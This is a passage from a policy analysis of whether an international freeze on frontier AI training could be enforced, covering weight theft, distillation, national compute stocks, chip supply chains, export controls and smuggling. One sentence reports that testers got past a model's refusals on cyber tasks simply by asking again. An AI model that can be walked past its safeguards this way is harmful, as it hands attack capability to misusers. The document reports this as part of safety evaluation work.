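The standard study is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They interviewed security and AI specialists and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at weights. They also sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and matched each class with a level of security. They concluded that protection against the strongest states would need much more investment over several years. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 because of concern about weapons, but it set its target below that level and excluded state programmes aimed specifically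 at the company.

Both documents predate the cyber models of 2026. The attackers in RAND's lower classes are probably more capable now than they were in 2024, but GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's simulated company does not prove that it could break into a real AI company, which would have security staff and strong models of its own.

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since neither thief nor victim would be eager to announce it. Weights have leaked by other routes. In 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first LLaMA model, and a copy was circulating freely online within about a week. Members of an agreement would have to guard their existing models for as long as the agreement lasted, possibly decades.

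### Do followers slow down when leaders stop?

Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their estimate assumes that the company would keep advancing at the same speed. But part of a follower's speed comes from copying the leader, and if the leader stops, those gains should run out once the follower has caught up.

Training compute offers some evidence of how much outsiders can take from existing models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about an eleventh of that compute. Ordinary algorithmic progress of 2.8× a year would have reduced the compute needed by only about 1.6× in that time. Copying and distillation could account for much of the remaining factor of seven, but so could tuning to public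 benchmarks or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

Followers have also failed to overtake the leaders. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to another comparison by Epoch AI. This would be expected if catching up were much easier than leading, though having less computing power would produce the same pattern. In an analysis of follower companies, Epoch AI argues that copying and distillation mainly help them catch up, and that they can pass the leader only by finding better methods themselves.

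The argument has weak points. Followers invent things too, and DeepSeek's training methods have spread to other companies. MiniMax and Z.ai could continue their own experiments after a freeze, with help from whatever AI models they already had. A freeze on training would not stop distillation either, unless members also restricted access to the models they kept running. Such restrictions may work, since Anthropic says early evidence suggests its newer defences cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But Chinese laboratories reportedly responded by turning to OpenAI.

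A simple model shows how much the answer matters. Suppose a follower trails by L months, a share s of its speed comes from copying, and copying helps less as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower reaches the frozen frontier after:

**T = (L / s) × ln(1 / (1 − s))**

After that it has nobody to copy and moves at only 1 − s of its old speed. With the six-month lag from Epoch AI's stricter test:

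| Share of speed from copying | Months to reach the frozen frontier | Months to go as far again beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Half | 8 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 11 | 24 |
| Nine tenths | 15 | 60 |

Nobody has measured s, and the model holds the follower's own research speed constant. More chips would raise that speed, and losing access to suppliers would lower it. Subject to those limits, copying brings the follower to the frontier only modestly sooner but greatly affects how fast it advances afterward. If the models that members already have are dangerous, as OpenAI's cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra implies, then by this argument members gain only a few months. If the danger they fear is a superintelligence well beyond today's models, they could gain years.

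Who is inside the agreement matters as much as s. The companies closest behind the leaders are Chinese, so an agreement between the United States and China would bind them. It would also cut off most of the supply of new open-weight models, which nearly all other outsiders rely on. An agreement without China would leave these companies free to keep developing and publishing models.

### What a freeze cannot undo

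A treaty could stop members from publishing new weights, but it could not recall those already published. AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. People can keep copies on private machines that no inspector knows about. The safeguards built into the weights are also weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

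Some of what is already public is useful to attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Outsiders would also keep the answers they had already collected from closed models, any weights they had stolen, and everything their engineers had learned about how the leading developers train their models.

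So a freeze signed in December 2026 would leave every outsider with a starting point at least as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each further month of open publication before signing would raise that minimum. The supply of open models might shrink even without a treaty, since Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, also argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.

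## Which countries could build a dangerous model from outside?

Every country can download the same open-weight models, so holdout states differ mainly in how many chips they have for training those models further or building better ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where the world's AI chips end up, using customs records and figures for domestic production. The method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains. Of the computing power supplied between 2022 and mid-2026, about 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India at 1.6%. In May Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, which turns the shares into rough stocks:

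| Country | Share of AI computing power | Rough stock in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 14 million |
| China | About 10% | 2 million |
| India | 1.6% | 0.3 million |
| All others together | About 16% | 3 million |

The American share of new computing power rose from 60–63% in 2022–24 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's yearly figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

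The stocks are less certain than the shares. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, roughly 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a world total of about 44 million, but the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so it may not cover the same sites as the 27%.

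China's figure is the least certain in the table. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Customs records can easily miss smuggled chips or place them in the wrong country. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents using two separate methods. One adds up the chips China has bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad, and the other works back from the compute Chinese models need for training and use. ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude.

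Older counts covered much less computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper, used Epoch AI's data on large clusters from May 2025 and gave the United States 75% of computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It put the American total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. Some popular rankings are unusable. Voronoi (2025) put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with over 23 million H100-equivalents from around 188,000 chips, which would make each chip worth about 120 H100s.

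A company can also control computing power in other countries by building data centres there. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

### If the United States or China stayed out

If the United States stayed outside the agreement, no member could match it. It receives most of the new chips, and its companies own most of the existing ones and train the strongest models. If the members stopped, they would slow only the countries already behind, and the United States would lose little except some competition and foreign ideas. Members could try to cut off its access to the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that American chips depend on, but Taiwan and the Netherlands both rely on American military protection.

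China would be a weaker holdout, but still a formidable one. Its whole stock of AI chips is not much larger than the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI alone had in 2025, and many Chinese companies share it. But a single large training run needs only part of that stock. A tenth of ChinaTalk's total, running at 35% of peak, would take under three months to do 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rough guess for GPT-6 Astra. The difficulty would be finding that many good chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

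Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain six months, but they show no calculation and cite one reference for both this estimate and the longer one for a joint pause. The figure fits the lags that Epoch AI measured. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated a similar figure of 6.5 months, reported in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). In that calculation, American companies train with roughly 16 times as much computation, which alone would give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation removes about half of that lead.

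Those numbers contain an assumption about speed. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, the resources behind frontier models, counting both larger runs and better algorithms, must grow about 13-fold a year. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is then a fourfold gap. How quickly a Chinese company closed it would depend on its rate of growth after the Americans stopped:

| Yearly growth in the Chinese company's resources | Months to close a fourfold gap |
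|---|---|
| 13-fold | 6.5 |
| Sixfold | 9 |
| Threefold | 15 |

Better algorithms alone have delivered roughly threefold growth. Growing 13-fold takes much larger clusters every year, and China is short of good chips, so six months looks like the fast end of the range, though it could be shorter if the company stole an American model. The two estimates are also less independent than they look, because the Institute for Progress used Epoch AI's index, which relies heavily on public benchmarks that tend to overstate how close followers are to the leaders.

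The second estimate, "a couple of years" for a joint American and Chinese pause, has even less evidence behind it. Poleg adds up the estimated training computation in Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the two countries account for nearly all of the frontier total. No third country has a lag that anyone could measure over time, so the figure has to be a judgement about how fast some country could assemble the chips and the people.

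### The Gulf states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money and energy, and they buy from abroad most of the other things they would need to train a large model. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. They planned a capacity of 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the first phase would power about 140,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under six months. Newer chips would do more computation with the same electricity.

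American officials decide how many of these chips arrive. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each if they met security and reporting rules. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, one of those allocations could do the same run in about nine months. Washington could stop further deliveries, but the chips already there might be enough. American companies run much of the Emirati capacity, and their staff could refuse to break the agreement. A host government could still seize a data center, though it would have to run the chips without the manufacturer's help.

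The UAE has less experience of training models than its data centres suggest. Its best-known early model, Falcon 180B (2023), took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university released with G42 in 2025, started from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 model. The Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* finds that Iran threatened the UAE's AI infrastructure during the conflict that began in February 2026, and that the country still relies on foreign talent. Most of those foreign engineers would come from member states, which could prosecute them on their return or revoke their passports if they stayed in the job.

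### Countries with engineers and industry

Britain, France, Israel, Japan, South Korea and India have more skilled people of their own but fewer chips. Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum (not the David Abecassis who worked on MIRI's draft) and his colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes a Canadian who has spent ten years at Google in California. London, for example, is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's strongest AI laboratories, but DeepMind belongs to an American company and trains its models on that company's chips.

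France has the clearest example of an independent developer. Mistral said in December 2025 that it had trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. Running at 35% of peak for 90 days, those chips would do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is eight times the limit in MIRI's draft and about a ninetieth of the guess for GPT-6 Astra. Europe's public machines are larger. Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 Nvidia chips, could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks, but it would need more than two and a half years to reach the 7 × 10²⁶ guessed for GPT-6 Astra.

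India is expanding faster, with foreign hardware. The cloud company Yotta had 4,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and now has 34,000, according to 世界新聞網's *印度不受美國監管限制 AI基建或取代馬來西亞、泰國地位*, and its chairman expects to add around 100,000 more in the next year. If every chip matched an H100 and they all worked together, Yotta would take almost two years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run with its current chips, or about six months with the planned additions. The conglomerates of Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani have promised $110 billion and $100 billion for AI infrastructure. But Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that Indian users leave much of the existing capacity idle, even at subsidised prices, so India is short of demand and experienced developers as well as chips.

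South Korea may have the strongest position of the six. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply over 260,000 chips to the government and to companies including Samsung and Hyundai. Samsung and SK Hynix also make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, which gives the country something to bargain with if members cut off its supply. Japan makes essential chip-manufacturing equipment and materials, and Israeli engineers design much of the networking that connects Nvidia's chips. None of these countries mass-produces a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

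Several middle powers could pool their compute. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) counted about 123,000 H100-equivalents working in Europe at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Their American figure is only about a tenth of the one in the table above, so their European figure is probably an undercount too. They expect Europe to have around 3.2 million by 2030 if it builds all confirmed and likely projects, while the United States would have at least 19.4 million.

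Europe's chips are spread across many clusters that are too small for a frontier training run. RAND proposes distributed training, in which data centres in different places train one model together. This would let developers use several modest power connections instead of one very large one and would spread the benefits among more countries, but it would not add any chips. If all 123,000 chips worked as one machine at 35% of peak, they would perform 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. That estimate is optimistic, because links between distant sites are slower than those inside a building and many of the chips already have other users.

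A training run is also only part of the work. If Europe needed as much experimentation as the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the whole project would occupy all of today's counted chips for two to five years. Copying known methods would shorten that, as would the new chips arriving each year. MIRI's figure of a couple of years is therefore plausible for a determined European project. But no single European country has this many chips, so governments would have to agree to pool theirs before any training began.

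A freeze by the United States and China would make it easier for other countries to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues expect the hardware and energy for the leading training run to cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, a pace no middle power can sustain alone. Under a freeze, the cost of catching up would stop rising and then fall as algorithms improved.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

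These three governments have obvious reasons to want dangerous models but poor access to the means of building them. The Russian company Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer was the fastest in Russia when it joined the public list of the world's fastest machines in 2021. It had 1,592 Nvidia chips, with about the combined computing power of 500 H100s. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take it about two months, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP nearly two years. Western governments have banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so any newer chips have had to come through middlemen or from China.

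Money alone would not be enough to build a dangerous model. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, at least six times the $50–250 million that developing a 10²⁵ FLOP model might cost. But North Korea would also need several thousand chips, a reliable electricity supply and engineers who had trained such models before. Stealing a finished model would be easier than training one. North Korea's hackers are experienced thieves, but nobody has shown that they could break into a leading AI company.

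All three countries can already run the published models, which are useful for cyberattacks, and could train them further on a modest cluster. Building a model more capable than anything the members have is well beyond their own resources. The main way they could do it is with help from China, so getting China to sign the agreement would do more to contain Russia and North Korea than any sanction on them.

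### What governments have said about limits

No government has formally proposed a ceiling on training, so none has had to accept or refuse one. Mr Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI comes closest to a refusal. China has expressed more support for international rules and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, but it has not offered to limit its own models.

Several middle powers have moved closer to accepting limits in principle. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 states and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would become severe. Britain, France, Israel, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed, as did the United States under President Biden, but China did not. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration.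 The UAE also signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement of September 2026. The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk and puts extra duties on their developers, though it does not forbid training them.

Votes on autonomous weapons are a rough guide to which other states might stay outside an agreement. In December 2024 Russia, North Korea and Belarus were the only states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on such weapons, which 166 supported. India had voted against a similar one a year earlier. A state can oppose rules for its army and still accept a cap on AI training, but Russia and North Korea have given no sign that they would accept one.

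Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The Gulf states, India and Europe depend on American chips and have signed general statements on AI, and both facts support that view. But signing did not require these governments to give up anything, because none of them was about to train a frontier model. A binding limit would require them to give up that option permanently.

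Recent events have made that option look more valuable. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline within days of its launch, after the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Abecassis and colleagues had already warned that countries without their own frontier models would have to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind. A freeze would remove some of the fear of falling behind, but the United States and China would still have the most capable existing models. Under MIRI's draft, only those two countries would govern the agreement at first. France or India could reasonably object to that arrangement without wanting to build a superintelligence.

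## Could outsiders get AI chips if the members refused to supply them?

Outsiders would keep the chips they had when the agreement began, but most would have to buy new ones from companies in a handful of countries. If those countries were members and blocked sales, these outsiders could get more chips only by smuggling. The main exception is China, the one likely outsider that already makes its own AI chips in large numbers.

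### Who makes the chips

An AI chip begins as a design. A factory prints the design onto discs of silicon called wafers, using lithography machines that draw patterns with light. A packaging plant then joins the processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. Very few companies can do any of this at the most advanced level, as MIRI explains in a post on countries that refuse to join its agreement:

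| Step | Suppliers | Where | How a refusal would affect an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly Nvidia | United States | Slowly, because engineers elsewhere can design chips too |
| Fabrication | Almost entirely TSMC | Taiwan | At once |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan | At once |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML alone | Netherlands | It would stop new factories, but existing ones could keep running for a time |
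| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Once stockpiles ran out |

Every chip has to pass through all of these steps, so a complete refusal at any one of them would stop new supplies. If TSMC stopped making chips for outsiders, it would not matter whether Nvidia was still willing to sell to them. Members would still want the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all in the agreement, in case one of them wavered. After China, South Korea's absence would cause the most trouble, because Samsung makes advanced processors as well as memory, though it would need ASML's machines to expand production.

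Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state and China would object to it signing a treaty, so it would probably have to take part through its own export laws.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is short. Inspectors could begin counting chips at known sites immediately. Chips that report their own location would reduce the number of visits needed, but they would first need better protection against tampering.

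### What American export controls achieved

The United States has refused to sell its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia got around the first version of the rules by selling the A800 and H800, slightly slower chips that fell just within the limits. In testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said former officials had told him that the government understood the problem by December 2022. The government did not close the gap until October 2023, and Nvidia's total sales to China in the meantime exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s.

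Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had sold almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, by the time Washington restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington allowed sales again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The rule that followed capped shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers and required an independent US laboratory to test the chips, among other conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies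 had asked to sell. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

Few of these H200 chips reached mainland China. In July an American official described exports so far as "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August but required most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. About 600,000 were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express.

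In 2026 Beijing kept out many of the chips that Washington had agreed to sell, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. A Chinese government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to continue that policy. If the H200s in Hong Kong all ran together at 35% of peak speed, they could do 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the guess for GPT-6 Astra, in about 40 days. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029.

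Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same article, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China. If he is right, they could have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones.

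The Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced computing on 16 November, after reports that it had overlooked smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. They also need one to supply any data centre, wherever it is, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

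The American rule's threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. That many chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in a little over six weeks. The rule aims to keep Chinese companies away from the frontier, so members would need a much stricter one to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Three groups have estimated how much banned computing power reached China. The first was the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank whose study CNAS (2025) covered 2024. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI followed with estimates that included 2025:

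| Period | Epoch AI's median, in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's 90% range | Other median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 | 103,000 (CNAS) |
| 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) |
| To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) |

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI assumed investigators had found somewhere between 10% and 80% of it. The rough agreement between the three groups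 is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's dealer model.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, which makes AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. One of them, a contractor, has pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, while the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, but Epoch AI infers from the rest of it that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. In the other case, Epoch AI relied on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company,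 had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia later counted at its sites.

Smaller cases have continued. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. On 1 October American agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small Californian technology company. He is accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

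NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that one of Mr Lui's alleged orders was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million in total. At that price, $300 million would buy around 8,500 H100s, assuming the usual eight per server. Those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, in about 40 days. One alleged smuggler may therefore have moved enough chips for a run of that size, even though smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

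An agreement should prevent chip smuggling better than the American export controls have. Smugglers bought from an open market in which Nvidia sold millions of chips a year and nobody tracked most of them afterwards. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would track each new chip to a monitored building. But chips would be scarcer, so smugglers could sell them for more and would have more to gain from bribing somebody.

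### What China can make for itself

After Nvidia's official exports to China paused in 2025, Huawei became the country's largest source of new AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. In a later study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. Together they would provide as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents Nvidia would produce. Huawei's total is roughly as much as Washington licensed for sale to China between December and May. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

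Outsiders would be limited partly by their factories. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds chances for a fault. SMIC gets far fewer good chips from a wafer than TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware, which also cites a JP Morgan estimate that one of Huawei's Ascend chips takes about eight months to make. TSMC needs about three months for similar chips. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a fault, which is probably why Huawei made the processors in the Ascend 950 smaller than those in its previous chip.

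Memory is the tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times as many as Huawei would need to make millions of Ascend processors a month. China's memory makers, led by CXMT, are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much it depends on other sources:

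| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that China can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei designed its slower-memory chips for running models rather than training them. Much of its earlier production depended on foreign parts, including a stockpile of 2.9 million processors made by TSMC, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would make the equivalent of around 1 million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China could supply would raise that to 11%, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

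Other Chinese designers compete for the same factories and memory. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but that depends on how many wafers SMIC will give it, according to Tom's Hardware. Software problems also make all these chips less useful. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

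### China as a member and China as a holdout

If China joined, almost nobody outside the agreement could make advanced AI chips. MIRI calls it "virtually impossible" for any outside country to do so against a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies. India, the Gulf states or Russia would have to reproduce several industries at once, which China has struggled to do with far more engineers and money. China's membership would also shrink the largest market for smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China today, but as a member its government would have to ban the sales and prosecute the dealers.

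If China stayed out, denial would slow it but probably would not stop it from training a model as large as today's best. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 Ascend chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, which would have the computing power of about 120,000 H100s. At 35% of peak speed, they could do 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months. That speed is generous given Huawei's software, and the estimate assumes that all the chips work together. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and would need more than nine months to do the same amount of computation at that speed.

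With 1% of Nvidia's output, China would fall further behind every year if the Americans kept training larger models. If they stopped, the level China had to reach would stay fixed while its chips accumulated. Denial would still cause a delay. A Chinese company that got no more chips would have to rely on better algorithms, which would lengthen the delay from the Institute for Progress's 6.5 months to about 15. A reasonable guess is that denial could add at most eight months for such a company, and Beijing could shorten that by pooling the chips that several companies already hold. China could also sell chips to other holdouts, although its own shortage would limit sales at first.

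### How long an outsider's chips would last

MIRI argues that the stock of useful chips outside the agreement would gradually shrink, because chips break down with use and become obsolete, but it gives no rate for either.

An outsider that could not buy new chips would quickly fall behind in a race to build larger models. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, an outsider whose stock equalled 10% of a year's sales would have the equivalent of less than 2% of a year's sales two years later. But an old chip does as many operations a second as it did when new. If members stopped making larger models, its only disadvantage would be that it used more electricity than newer chips for the same work. An outsider that wanted a dangerous model would probably pay for the extra electricity.

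Breakdowns would still reduce the stock, but better algorithms could make up for them. Suppose a fraction f of the chips fails each year and the FLOP needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r. The useful capacity of the stock then changes each year by a factor of:

**(1 − f) × r**

It shrinks only if f is larger than 1 − 1/r:

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Share of chips that must fail each year to cancel it |
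|---|---|
| Threefold | 67% |
| Twofold | 50% |
| 1.5-fold | 33% |
| 1.1-fold | 9% |

An outsider that started with 1,000 H100s and lost a tenth of them every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, would have about 590 after five years. If algorithms had improved twofold a year, those chips could do as much as about 19,000 H100s running today's algorithms. If algorithms had improved only 1.1-fold a year, they could do as much as about 950. An isolated group with few researchers might progress at close to the slower rate, especially if members enforced MIRI's proposed ban on publishing more efficient training methods. China's rate would be closer to the faster one.

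MIRI's argument that outsiders' chips would wear out therefore applies best to small, isolated outsiders, and even they would lose computing power only slowly. The date the agreement is signed could matter more than the rate at which chips fail. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and outsiders keep buying the same share, each year of delay would leave them with about 2.5 times as much computing power when the refusal began.

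## Could a company escape the limits by moving to a country that has not joined?

An AI company can change its address in a few weeks, but the chips and data centres it needs are much harder to move. Suppose a company in a member state decides to leave after the limits take effect, and a holdout state offers to take it in. These are rough estimates of how long each part of the move would take:

| Part of the company | Time to move or replace it | What members could still reach |
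|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Weeks for a new company, months to move the parent | Offices, money and directors left behind |
| Code and model weights | Hours | Nothing, once a copy is abroad |
| Staff | Weeks for volunteers, up to a year for hundreds of people with families | Their citizenship, property and freedom to travel |
| Its own chips | Weeks, if the home state allows the export | Every chip still in the country |
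| Data centre | Days to rent one, four months to two years to build one | Spare parts, software and foreign operators |
| Customers | No move needed, since they buy online | Payments, and sales in member states |
| Investors | Weeks, if a government steps in | Funds and banks in member states |

Moving a parent company can be expensive as well as slow. In September, one German start-up was spending millions to move its parent company out of the United States, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026).

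Building a new data centre usually takes longest. xAI equipped its first Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory. Seventeen months after announcing Stargate UAE, OpenAI and its partners had still not opened its first phase, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The company could not legally take its chips with it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members must give the technical body 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for its approval, which it would normally refuse if the chips were going to a non-member. But these rules would begin only when the agreement took force, and members would then have 120 days to gather their large clusters into monitored buildings. A company that saw the treaty coming could ship its chips while governments were still negotiating. Members could prevent this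 by freezing chip exports on the day talks began.

### American chips in possible host countries

A company that left later would need chips already in the host country. Several possible hosts are acquiring them in large numbers, with American permission.

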